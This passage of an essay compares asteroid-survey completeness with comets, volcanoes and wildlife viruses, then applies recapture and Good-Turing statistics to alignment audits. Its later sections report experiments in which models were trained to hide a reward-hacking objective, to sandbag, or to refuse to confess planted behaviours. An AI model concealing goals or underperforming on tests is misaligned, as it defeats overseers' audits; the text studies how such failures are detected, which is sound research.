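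In 83% of the cases where Rubin fails to discover a large asteroid, it detects the asteroid at least once but not on enough nights within two weeks for the software to calculate an orbit. Other telescopes could follow up some of these detections. Cheng and colleagues also simulated a system like the planned Argus Array, which would photograph the whole visible sky almost continuously. Such a system could recover some of the asteroids that Rubin sees too rarely, but it is much less sensitive than Rubin and would find most of its impactors only in the last few weeks before impact.

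Astronomers rarely get even a day's warning before a small asteroid hits Earth. They have discovered only eleven asteroids before impact, all less than a day ahead (Chow, Jurić and colleagues, 2026, *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST*). The largest was about 6 m across. Nobody discovered the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 beforehand, though it was about 19 m across. Using records of 343 impacts, Chow and colleagues estimate that Rubin will find one or two impactors a year, or about 4% of those larger than 1 m, typically a day and a half ahead.

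Short warnings don't count towards completeness, but they can save lives. Stokes and colleagues estimated that a search designed for asteroids above 140 m would also give warning of 60 to 90% of impacts by objects as small as 50 m.

### What completeness leaves out

Finding 2024 YR4 did not change the official completeness figure, which covers only asteroids at least 140 m across. The asteroid is about 60 m across, and by Scientific American's numbers, only about 7% of asteroids of roughly that size are in the catalogue.

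Finding an asteroid above the threshold retires its risk for only about a century. An asteroid that astronomers have cleared until 2126 could still hit in 2150. The forecast moves forward each year only if somebody keeps running the calculations and observes the asteroid again when its orbit becomes too uncertain.

The count excludes long-period comets. Stokes and colleagues compared how often comets and asteroids came within 15 million km of Earth between 1900 and mid-2016. They counted 649 approaches by asteroids larger than about 0.9 km and only two by long-period comets, both in 1983. A comet would release about 30% more energy on impact than an asteroid of the same size, because its much higher speed outweighs its lower density. The team concluded that the 2003 estimate, which attributed about 1% of the risk to these comets, still held.

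The National Research Council also warned that comets with periods under 200 years could dominate the threat once asteroid searches are finished, because astronomers are unlikely to detect them long before a close approach. Stokes and colleagues, however, put the threat from these comets at less than 3% of that from near-Earth objects and expect surveys to find most of the comets well in advance.

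Long-period comets are much harder to deal with. Astronomers rarely discover one before it comes inside Jupiter's orbit, and from there it can reach Earth in nine months. Gas escaping from the comet also pushes it in ways that are hard to predict. In 1996 Paul Chodas studied how much warning astronomers would have by changing the calculated orbits of two real comets so that they would hit Earth. For Hyakutake, the calculated chance of an impact reached 5% only 50 days before impact and 50% 20 days before. For the larger Hale-Bopp, which astronomers had discovered much earlier, it reached 5% a year before impact and 50% in the last three months. Stokes and colleagues suggest that large infrared telescopes near Jupiter's orbit might find such comets sooner, but doubt that this would lengthen the warning by much.

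## Why asteroid risk can be measured this way

Astronomers use the same telescopes to look for asteroids and long-period comets, either of which could hit Earth. They can report what share of the large asteroids they have found, but not what share of the comets. This measure depends on seven conditions, and most other hazards meet only some of them.

### The conditions

Completeness is a fraction, so everyone has to count the same units. An asteroid is a separate object, and two astronomers can compare the orbits they calculated to tell whether they saw the same one. Droughts don't have such clear boundaries, so one researcher might count three where another counts one, and they would get different percentages.

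The population also has to stay much the same during the search. Asteroids from the strongest resonances typically last two million years. If all near-Earth objects (NEOs) did, about one in 20,000 would disappear and be replaced each century. That would mean about one replacement every 2,000 years among asteroids above 1 km, and roughly one per century among those above 140 m. NASA's 2003 team estimated that about half of all NEOs are on orbits where they survive much longer, so the real turnover is probably slower.

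Fast turnover would limit completeness however long the search went on. Suppose searchers find a share *a* of the missing units each year, and a unit lasts *L* years on average before a new, unknown one replaces it. Completeness then levels off at:

C = a / (a + 1/L)

If searchers find 5% of the undiscovered units each year, completeness can rise above 99.99% when units last two million years, but it never gets past 33% when they last ten years.

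Photographing an asteroid doesn't change how easy it is to photograph again. Biologists who tag animals can't assume the same about animals, because an animal may avoid traps after its first capture. Suppose asteroids behaved that way, and a catalogue listed 800 out of 1,000. If a new survey detected half of the unknown asteroids but only a quarter of the known ones, it would find 100 unknown and 200 known. The re-detection ratio would be 67%, so astronomers would estimate a total of 1,200 and think that 400 were missing, when only 200 were. If known asteroids became easier to detect instead, the catalogue would look more complete than it was.

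To estimate risk from a count of asteroids, searchers need a trait they can observe that predicts how much harm an impact would do. That trait is size, which astronomers can estimate roughly from brightness. Doubling the diameter multiplies the mass, and therefore the energy at a given speed, by eight. Speed matters less, since a long-period comet typically arrives at 55 km/s and an asteroid at 23 km/s, which gives the comet about six times the energy of an asteroid of equal mass. If harm depended on something telescopes couldn't detect, a survey could find 90% of all asteroids and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

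Finding an asteroid retires its risk only because gravity determines nearly all of its path, which lets astronomers predict where it will go. Without that prediction, they would know the asteroid existed but would have no reason to lower the number of deaths expected from it.

The forecast also has to remain valid for a long time. Meteorologists use physics too, but a forecast of a calm week doesn't rule out a hurricane later in the season. Astronomers can add the asteroids they rule out as threats this year to those they ruled out in 2005 because the earlier results still hold.

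Finally, different searches have to overlap. If one survey covered only the northern sky and another only the southern, and no asteroid ever crossed between them, the surveys would have no detections in common, and astronomers couldn't use repeat detections to estimate how many asteroids they had missed. Real surveys overlap on most orbits, but asteroids that stay inside Earth's orbit always appear close to the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can hardly look. In 2010 the National Research Council described their number as very uncertain. Simulations partly fill this gap. NASA's 2003 team modeled how asteroids drift inward from the main belt and estimated that only about 20 asteroids of roughly 1 km or more stay inside Earth's orbit.

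### Hazards that meet only some of the conditions

| Condition | Near-Earth asteroids | Long-period comets | Volcanoes | Wildlife viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, countable units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the definition |
| Little change in a century | Yes | No, different comets arrive each year | Mostly | No |
| No reaction to observation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible trait that tracks harm | Size | Size, but gas and dust hide it | No reliable one | No reliable one |
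| Predictable future | For about a century | For months, after discovery | For days to months at best | No |
| Stays cleared | For about a century | Until it returns | No | No |
| Overlapping searches | Yes, on most orbits | Rarely | Yes, but less so for old eruptions | In a few species |

Long-period comets are hard to catalogue because they are almost never nearby. NASA's 2003 team counted 1,324 known asteroids that come about as close to the Sun as Earth does or closer. They take about three years per orbit on average, so together they make about 441 visits a year. The 451 known long-period comets that come equally close take at least 200 years per orbit, so together they make at most about two visits a year. A ten-year survey gets about three chances to see a typical asteroid but at most one to see a given comet, which then leaves for centuries. Cataloguing that comet does almost nothing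 to reduce the risk from those still on their way.

Astronomers can still estimate the danger from these long-period comets, but they have no practical way to retire it with surveys. Zdenek Sekanina and Donald Yeomans used records of how close comets came to Earth over 700 years to estimate that one hits about every 43 million years. Harold Levison and co-authors estimated the number of dormant comets, which no longer give off gas and so look like asteroids. In their simulation, surveys found one in every 22,000 dormant comets. Real surveys had found two, which implies a total of 44,000, give or take 31,000. Completeness is therefore below 0.01%.

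Volcanoes are much easier to list. Geologists know of more than a thousand that have erupted in the past 12,000 years, but they can't rule out an eruption at any of them over the next century the way astronomers can rule out an impact by a particular asteroid. Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years before its 1991 eruption, one of the largest of the twentieth century. Instruments can detect earthquakes, swelling ground and escaping gas before an eruption, which may give people time to leave.

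Volcanologists estimate how complete their record of past eruptions is. Erosion removes old ash layers and younger deposits bury them, so the record is less complete further back in time. Suppose geologists know of ten huge eruptions in the past 100,000 years and estimate that they have found half of them. The estimated rate then doubles from one every 10,000 years to one every 5,000. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and co-authors corrected for such gaps and estimated that eruptions of at least 1,000 gigatonnes happen about once every 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000. An earlier estimate was once every 45,000 years or more.

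Finding an unknown asteroid usually lowers the estimated risk, whereas finding ash from an unknown eruption tends to raise it. A complete record of past eruptions would help volcanologists estimate the risk more accurately, but it would not retire any of it.

### A catalogue of wildlife viruses

Many new infectious diseases in people come from wild animals, so some scientists have proposed finding animal viruses before they spread to people. This is probably the closest anyone has come to copying the asteroid approach for another hazard.

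Anthony, Epstein and colleagues wanted to find out how many viruses a single species carries (*A Strategy To Estimate Unknown Viral Diversity in Mammals*, 2013). They took about 1,900 samples (urine, throat swabs and droppings) from Indian flying foxes, a species of fruit bat, in Bangladesh. They tested the samples for nine groups of viruses and found 55 viruses, 50 of them new to science.

They estimated the number still missing from how often the rare viruses turned up. If many viruses appear in only one sample, there are probably many others that appear in none. The estimate is approximately:

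S = S(found) + Q₁² / 2Q₂

Here Q₁ is the number of viruses that appeared in exactly one sample, and Q₂ is the number that appeared in exactly two. The team used only the 1,092 samples it had tested for all nine groups. Those samples contained 44 viruses, and the estimated total was 58. The other samples had brought the number found to 55, so Anthony and colleagues concluded that they had found most of the bat's viruses in these groups.

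That conclusion is less secure than 55 out of 58 suggests. Across all the samples, 18 viruses appeared once and nine appeared twice, which gives an estimated total of 73. This figure is rough because the team didn't test every sample for every viral group. Five of the 18 also seem to have come from people, livestock or birds, perhaps through shared drinking water. Leaving them out lowers the estimate to about 59. The total therefore depends heavily on whether a virus from another species counts as one of the bat's own, and also on how different two genetic sequences must be to count as separate viruses.

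The team then multiplied 58 by the 5,486 known mammal species to get about 320,000 viruses. This assumes that every species carries as many viruses as this bat and that no two species share any. They estimated that finding them all would cost $6.3 billion but finding 85% would cost only $1.4 billion, because the rarest viruses take by far the most sampling. For the bat alone, reaching 85% would have taken about 500 more samples, and the remaining 15% would have taken another 5,500.

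In 2018 another group proposed the Global Virome Project, a ten-year, $1.2 billion effort to find most of the animal viruses that might infect people. The group estimated that mammals and waterfowl carry more than 1.6 million unknown viruses from the 25 families known to infect humans. Researchers would sample the species and places likely to have the most unknown viruses and publish the results in an open database. They would then use machine learning to predict which viruses were most likely to spread to people.

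Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen opposed this approach in a 2018 comment in *Nature*, *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction*, because they did not think a catalogue of animal viruses would predict pandemics. In *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* (2021), Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes argue that many viruses evolve so quickly that researchers would have to keep sampling the same animals. The mix of viruses also varies across a species' range. They recommend testing people who work closely with animals, as well as the animals themselves.

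Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total either. Wille and colleagues cite a newer figure of 40,000 mammal viruses, an eighth of the 320,000 from the bat study. Even in well-studied animals, most viruses found are new. Scientists had been studying bird viruses for a century when three studies of Australian waterbirds found 42 new ones. On average, about 80% of the viruses in each study were new, so in asteroid terms the re-detection ratio was about 20%.

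The newly found viruses also differ from those already known. In 2008, about 90% of known fish viruses caused disease, but by 2020 fewer than 20% did, probably because researchers had begun to sample healthy fish. Anyone who had used the 2008 list to estimate the danger of undiscovered fish viruses would have greatly overestimated it.

In *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* (2022), Gibb, Albery and colleagues looked for signs that the search for mammal viruses was nearing its end. They used 6,571 records of a virus in a particular mammal species, dating from 1930 to 2018. The discovery rate was constant or rising in every major group of mammals. Rankings of bat species by number of known viruses also changed greatly between 2001 and 2018, with a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order.

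More sampling could eventually solve some of these problems, as it did for asteroids, but even a complete list of viruses wouldn't show which one will cause the next pandemic. According to *The future of zoonotic risk prediction*, as many as one in five known mammal viruses may be able to infect people. *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences* reports that a close relationship to a known human virus is a poor guide to whether a virus can infect people, and that some models that relied on it did worse than random guessing. Models that used the virus's genome did much better, but they predict only whether it can infect humans. To cause a pandemic, a virus must also spread easily from person to person.

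Discovering a virus also doesn't rule it out as a threat. In *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*, Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025) list 11 viruses, of the roughly 250 known to infect people, that scientists discovered in animals or insects before the first human outbreak. Two of them are Zika, discovered in 1947, and monkeypox, discovered in 1958. The World Health Organization declared international emergencies over them in 2016 and 2022.

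### What the virus hunters reply

Carlos Morel, one of the scientists who proposed the Global Virome Project, defended it after the COVID-19 pandemic in a paper with Fonseca, *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction, prevention, and control* (2023). They argue that the project's $1.2 billion cost is tiny compared with the pandemic's estimated cost of $16 trillion. They cite the argument that the project would be worth supporting even if it shortened the next pandemic by only a month. They also expect a reference database to help doctors identify a new virus faster.

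The cost argument is good if the catalogue would shorten a pandemic, but the critics doubt it would. The database argument is stronger, because a library of known viruses could help identify an outbreak even if nobody had predicted it.

Fonseca and Morel also counted 243 papers that cited the proposal and classified 96 as supportive, 13 as opposed and the rest as neutral. This shows that the idea was popular among researchers who wrote about it, but not that it would work. They concede that the project would have no chance in its original form because the pandemic damaged international cooperation, and they suggest national projects instead.

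PREDICT, a US-funded programme, had already tried a smaller version. From 2009 to 2020 it worked with partners in more than 30 countries and collected over 500,000 samples, mainly from more than 70,000 animals. Aatresh and Lipsitch report that it found only one new virus species known to cause disease in humans, which researchers discovered while helping to investigate a human outbreak. That result is weak evidence about the other new viruses, some of which may yet infect people. But the programme did not show that a catalogue can identify a threat in advance.

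In *The value of virological research in wildlife*, Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026) object that the two researchers judged virus discovery mainly by whether it led to vaccines. They call this an extremely high bar, since vaccines take many years to develop and are hard to test against a virus that isn't circulating. They point to more practical benefits, such as identifying bat colonies that carry Marburg virus so that local people can avoid infection. In *Reply to Lowen et al., “The value of virological research in wildlife”* (2026), Lipsitch and Aatresh respond that leading supporters of virus discovery had themselves promised vaccines.

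Both sides agree that simply cataloguing wildlife viruses probably has little direct benefit for public health. Lowen and colleagues most strongly defend studies that track known dangers in particular places, which is closer to monitoring a volcano than to surveying asteroids.

### How much the institutions matter

Asteroid research is also unusually well organised. NASA pays for most of the searching, and by 2010 it funded most of the Minor Planet Center and all of the office that calculates impact risks. One agency could therefore ask its own experts for a population estimate, a damage model and a recommended goal, as it did in 2003.

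The Minor Planet Center lets researchers combine the results of many surveys. According to the National Research Council, it matches new measurements to known objects and posts possible new NEOs online, so other observers can follow them up within minutes. By 2010 the LINEAR survey had discovered 2,210 NEOs, Catalina more than 2,400 and Spacewatch, another survey in Arizona, more than 700. Without a shared catalogue, none of these surveys could have told which of its detections were repeats. The University of Pisa also calculates impact risks, using a separate public system, so researchers can compare its results with NASA's.

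Virus researchers have no clearing house as fast as the one for asteroids. Wille and colleagues found that the official list of virus species omits many that researchers have already described. One risk study that relied on the list covered 66 bird viruses, about 14% of those known. Researchers have reported several shrew viruses only once and have published no follow-up on which other animals carry them. A better clearing house would help fill these gaps, but researchers couldn't use it to predict how a virus will evolve.

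The legal goal had less influence on the measure, because researchers had proposed both size thresholds and calculated the expected deaths before Congress passed the 2005 Act. The Act added a target and a deadline that auditors could judge NASA against.

Comets are the best evidence that nature matters more than institutions here. The same agency funds the search for comets and asteroids, with the same telescopes and the same clearing house for measurements, yet astronomers can't retire the risk from long-period comets by cataloguing them. PREDICT also suggests that nature matters more. It had a large public funder, partners around the world and a decade to work, but its list of new viruses couldn't be converted into an amount of pandemic risk removed.

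Measuring asteroid risk also required good institutions. Asteroids were just as countable and predictable in 1981, when Spacewatch began, but there was no systematic survey from which to estimate how many were undiscovered. For any other hazard, including alignment failures, the first things to check are whether it is predictable and whether it stays cleared, because governments can fund overlapping searches and a shared catalogue but can't give a hazard either of those properties.

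## Counting alignment failures and estimating those unseen

To build an alignment version of the asteroid measure, researchers would first have to choose what to count and estimate how many there are, as astronomers did. The evidence comes mostly from audits of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In an audit, people or other AI systems question a model and sometimes examine its internal calculations, looking for behaviour its developers did not intend.

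### What to count

The most obvious unit to count is a type of bad behaviour in one model, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The total would be every type the model would show in any conversation it might have, which depends on who uses the model and for what. It also depends on how finely auditors divide behaviour into types. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each model in *AuditBench* to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user all the time, agreeing with users who are wrong, and getting peppier as the conversation goes on. One auditor might count these three as separate types and another as a single type, sycophancy. The AI auditors in the study ran into this problem when they read summaries that plainly described the growing pep and took it for sycophancy.

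A hidden objective is a goal that influences a model's behaviour but that the model does not reveal. Counting objectives should give a shorter list than counting behaviours, since one objective can produce many behaviours. For example, a model that secretly aims to make users emotionally attached to it might flatter them, ask personal questions and try to prolong conversations. Completeness would be the percentage of a model's hidden objectives that auditors have found. If a model has only one, that percentage can only be 0% or 100%, and auditors who have found one don't know whether there is another. The percentage is more meaningful across many models. Counting objectives also assumes that models have definite goals rather than a loose collection of habits.

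Researchers could also count the parts of a model's computation that they can explain. Here the total is known, because the developer has every number the model calculates with. The count would be complete when the explained parts together accounted for everything the model does, but most of those parts have nothing to do with failures.

Finally, developers could count known routes to catastrophe, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. "All of them" then means everything on a list that somebody wrote, so a developer really could reach 100%. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) works out the arithmetic for mathematical models of decision-making systems. Each requirement on a fixed list has a severity weight w and a chance q that one random test exposes a violation of it. After k tests, the expected weight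 of the violations that no test has exposed is:

R = Σ w × (1 − q)^k

A violation that 1% of tests would expose has a 37% chance of going undetected in 100 tests. This calculation is sound, but it covers only listed requirements.

AuditBench shows how much a completed list of tests can miss. One of its tools, Petri, runs a model through 106 prepared scenarios, most of them about high-stakes sabotage. After all 106 had been run, AI auditors who could read the most worrying results identified the model's bad behaviour in 30.9% of attempts, slightly less often than auditors who had only chatted with the model.

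Of these units, types of behaviour are the most similar to asteroids, because auditors can observe them one at a time and don't know the total in advance.

### Estimating the total from two audits

Suppose two teams audit the same model independently. The first finds 40 types of failure, the second finds 50, and 20 types are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 types, so by the logic of repeat detections it found about half of all types, which puts the total at 100:

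N = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 types, or 70% of the estimated total. A version of the formula with a small correction gives a total of 99. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies that version to links within a computer-checked proof.

Suppose the model has another 60 types of failure that neither team could have found, perhaps because both teams tested only in English and these failures occur only in other languages. The teams would still find 40 and 50 types, with 20 in common, and would still conclude that they had found 70% of the total. The true share would be 70 out of 160, or 44%. The two lists would not reveal the mistake, but a third audit with a very different method might. If it found 30 types and only 10 of them were among the 70 already known, the re-detection ratio would be 33%, and the earlier estimate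 of 70% would look much too high.

As with asteroids on hard-to-observe orbits, the completeness estimate is also too high if some failures are merely harder to find than others. The success rates in AuditBench can be used to gauge the size of this error. Averaged over all tools, auditors identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If there were 100 failures, half with the first chance of detection and half with the second, two independent audits would each find about 37, with about 16 in common. The estimated total would then be 86 and the estimated completeness 67%, although the audits would have found only 58% of the failures. Real failures probably vary more in how hard they are to find, since these rates are averages over 14 very different behaviours.

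Auditors also have to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same failure, and they have only written descriptions to compare, where astronomers have orbits. If they fail to recognise five of the 20 matches, the overlap drops to 15, the estimated total rises to 133 and completeness falls to 56%. If they wrongly merge five pairs of different failures, the overlap rises to 25, the total falls to 80 and completeness rises to 81%. Disagreement about a few matches can therefore move completeness by 10 percentage points or more in either direction.

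Software engineers have faced these problems for decades. Stephen Eick and co-authors introduced the method to software inspection by treating each inspector's list of defects as a separate catch. They applied it to 13 review sessions but couldn't check its estimates, because nobody knew the true number of defects. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts later versions of the method by whether they allow for some bugs being harder to find and some testers being better at finding them. Versions that allow for these differences need more data. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a usable estimate needs at least four inspectors. By that standard, two audits of an AI model are too few.

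### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, needs only one audit. It estimates a different quantity, the probability that the next observation will show something nobody has seen before.

Suppose auditors read 1,000 transcripts of conversations with a model and find 12 types of failure that appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next transcript shows a new type is:

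U = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

This is because a transcript shows a type that is absent from the other 999 only if it contains one of those 12. If each of the 12 is in a different transcript, then 12 of the 1,000 transcripts would show a new type to someone who had read all the others. The 1,001st transcript should therefore have about a 12 in 1,000 chance of showing a new type.

The formula that Anthony and colleagues used for bat viruses can also estimate the number of unseen types from the same data. If another six types appeared exactly twice, about 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 types remain unseen. Together they would account for 1.2% of conversations, or about 0.1% each.

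*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to look for faults. A week of fuzzing without a fault doesn't prove that there are none, and testers had no good way to measure how much assurance it gave. Böhme treats each input as a caught animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. He then uses the Good-Turing estimate to calculate the residual risk, which in this field means the chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. He tested the approach on six programs with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging for AI audits, because the fuzzer chose new inputs partly from earlier results, as human auditors do. But it also produced far more inputs than any auditor could read.

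The estimate goes wrong when several new types appear in the same transcript. If all 12 of the types seen once had appeared in just three of the 1,000 transcripts, the chance that the next transcript would contain a new type would be 0.3%. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, correct for this by counting the tests that contain something seen only once, instead of the things themselves. On eight programs, the typical error fell to a fifth of its previous size. Failures in AI models may well cluster in the same way, since a conversation that has gone wrong once can easily go wrong in several ways.

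A more serious limitation is that the 1.2% applies only to transcripts like those in the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, note that a fuzzer's inputs have little to do with how people use a program. Ten bugs behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen, yet a fuzzer might hit the ten more often. They therefore sample users' own reports to estimate the chance that a user meets an unknown bug. For an AI model, 1,000 transcripts written by auditors support a forecast about the next auditor's transcript, but a forecast about users requires a sample of real conversations, which would also reduce the problem of models recognising tests.

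Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's estimate, which they describe as a conservative upper bound, exceeds the true value only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, samples of 50 reports gave an average estimate of 8.1%, compared with a true average of 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 43% of the samples. A developer who wanted a safety margin would therefore have to add one to the estimate.

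Even a good estimate leaves room for rare failures. At 1.2%, a million conversations would include about 12,000 with a type of failure the auditors had never seen. If no type had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but unseen failures that occur in 0.3% of conversations still have a 5% chance of never showing up in 1,000 transcripts. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would almost certainly not show up. Deliberate misuse is a further problem because people who try to misuse a popular model will often have more time than its auditors had, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its version of the estimate to attackers with no more resources and no better tools than the tester.

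Checking the accuracy of these estimates requires knowing how many faults there are. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating large artificial programs in which it is known exactly which parts a test can reach. For real programs, it proposes grouping the same test results into shorter and longer periods, since a reliable estimate should come out about the same either way. Auditors could similarly group the same transcripts into smaller and larger batches. They can also create a case with a known fault by training one into a model and asking somebody else to find it.

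### Experiments with planted failures

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and co-authors, reports the first prominent experiment of this kind for hidden objectives. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed to find it.

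The result suggests that access matters a great deal. It doesn't give a detection rate for failures in general, though, because all four teams were looking for the same one. Even for this objective, three successes out of four are compatible with a detection rate from about 20% to 99%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task for auditors. Sandbagging means that a model performs worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners produced a mixture of sandbagging and harmless models, and gave the harmless ones odd habits to make them look suspicious. The other team could not reliably tell the two kinds apart and raised several false alarms. False alarms can distort a completeness estimate. When two audits raise different ones, their lists get longer but the overlap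 doesn't, so the estimated total rises even though there are no more real failures. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to calculate a detection rate.

AuditBench is large enough to give one. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and modify. They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training the model either on example conversations showing the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models in total.

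The auditor was also an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate AI system judged whether any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has another AI system write many fragments of text for the model to continue. This can bring out things that the model wouldn't say in a conversation.

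Success rates varied widely around the average. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat. Success sometimes depended heavily on the tool. Chat alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 attempt out of 16, while two of the other tools exposed it in 15.

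These rates also depend on the auditor's skill. When given a basic version of the text-continuation tool, the auditor never used it in two thirds of the attempts. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one would probably find more. But it also had two advantages that it would not have in practice. It was told that there was something to find, and it could make ten guesses, which were checked against the correct answer.

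### From planted failures to natural ones

With a detection rate, auditors can estimate a total from a single audit, as astronomers can from a single telescope. Suppose auditors find 30 natural failures, meaning ones that nobody planted. The following table shows what four of the AuditBench rates would imply:

| Detection rate on planted failures | Source of the rate | Implied total | Still unseen |
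|---|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | Best tool, easy models | 35 | 5 |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 52 | 22 |
| 35.5% | Chat alone, all models | 85 | 55 |
| 22.2% | Average of all tools, hardest models | 135 | 105 |

Estimates of the number of unseen failures vary by a factor of about 20. For a given tool, most of the remaining uncertainty is about which planted failures the natural ones resemble.

An obvious objection is that planted failures may not resemble natural ones. They could be easier to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal workings, whereas a failure that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. They could also be harder to find. Researchers deliberately trained the AuditBench models not to confess, and most models with natural failures have had no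 such training. Taylor and colleagues add that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without first writing out a plan that auditors could read. A model that came up with sandbagging by itself might write one out.

Supporters of planted failures can reply that researchers should plant them in many different ways and report the whole range of results, as AuditBench does. They can also point out that Nesvorný and colleagues used main-belt asteroids to test a survey of near-Earth ones.

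But that worked because a faint main-belt asteroid is a good stand-in for a near-Earth one of the same brightness and speed. Nobody has found the equivalent of brightness for alignment failures. AuditBench shows that the training method affects how hard a failure is to find, but auditors looking for a natural failure don't know which training method, if any, produces similar failures.

Natural failures that other auditors have already found could serve as test objects instead. A new team would audit the model without seeing a list of these failures, and its detection rate would be the share of the list it found. This avoids the objection about planting, but the rate would be too high for the same reason that the re-detection ratio for asteroids is too high.

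Experiments with planted failures are good evidence of which tools help an auditor and how much an auditor can miss, but they don't yet support an estimate of how many natural failures a model has. If a tool fails to expose 42% of planted behaviours, a developer has little reason to believe that it exposes nearly all natural ones.

AuditBench did not remove the faults that Llama already had. An auditor that reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour would have failed the test, even though the fault was real.

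### How much of a model researchers can explain

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. A common approach is to build a replacement from simpler parts that people can understand, and then check how closely it behaves like the original. The main results from 2025 and 2026 use different yardsticks:

- Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced one of the two main kinds of component in a small 18-layer model. Their best replacement gave the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left the other kind, which controls how information moves between words, as it was.
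- Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even there, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
- Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, broke down nearly all of a four-layer model and recovered between 8% and 27% of its training, in a sense that needs some explanation.

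A language model predicts text better as its training goes on. A replacement that recovers 27% predicts text as well as the original did when its training was 27% complete. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one earlier result on this measure, 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4. Their result covers a whole model, but a tiny one, with 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). One model may also have been trained more efficiently than the other, which would affect the comparison.

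The team split the model's calculations into about 10,000 simple pieces, of which about 205 matter for any given word. The 27% figure comes from a test in which the team weakened, by random amounts, the pieces that supposedly didn't matter. Keeping only the pieces that did matter gave between 8% and 12%, depending on the threshold for counting a piece as mattering. With every piece switched on, the figure was 82%. The choice of measure matters just as much. The standard measure of prediction error was 2.84 for the 27% version and 2.71 for the original, a difference of only 5%.

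A high score doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the model. An exact copy would score 100% and explain nothing, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues also required the pieces to be simple and few. Their replacement was also fragile. When they searched for the most harmful way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces, a short search did moderate damage, but a search eight times as long made the output almost unrelated to the original's. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field must rely on fairly weak tests for now, because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones.

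Another method, the natural language autoencoder, uses one AI system to describe a model's internal state in plain English and a second that tries to reconstruct the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual score, which is the share of the variation between internal states that the reconstructions capture. This score resembles a completeness figure, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be true, and that a good overall reconstruction doesn't show that each claim in them is correct. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions help with audits, for example by revealing that a model had made something up. Performance on all their tests improved early in training, but on some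 of the audit tests it got worse with much longer training.

None of these percentages is a share of risk, mainly because they are averages over ordinary text. Suppose a replacement leaves out a mechanism that matters for only one word in a million but makes the model do something terrible there. If the prediction error on those words is 10 points higher without the mechanism, the average error rises by 0.00001. The gap between the original and the 27% version is 0.13, which is 13,000 times as large. Researchers could therefore close nearly all of that gap and still miss the dangerous mechanism.

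Asteroid surveys could retire most of the risk with a very incomplete catalogue, because the most dangerous asteroids were also the easiest to find. But the easiest mechanisms to find in a language model are those it uses all the time to process ordinary text, and there is no reason to expect those to be the dangerous ones.

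## Converting found alignment failures into risk removed

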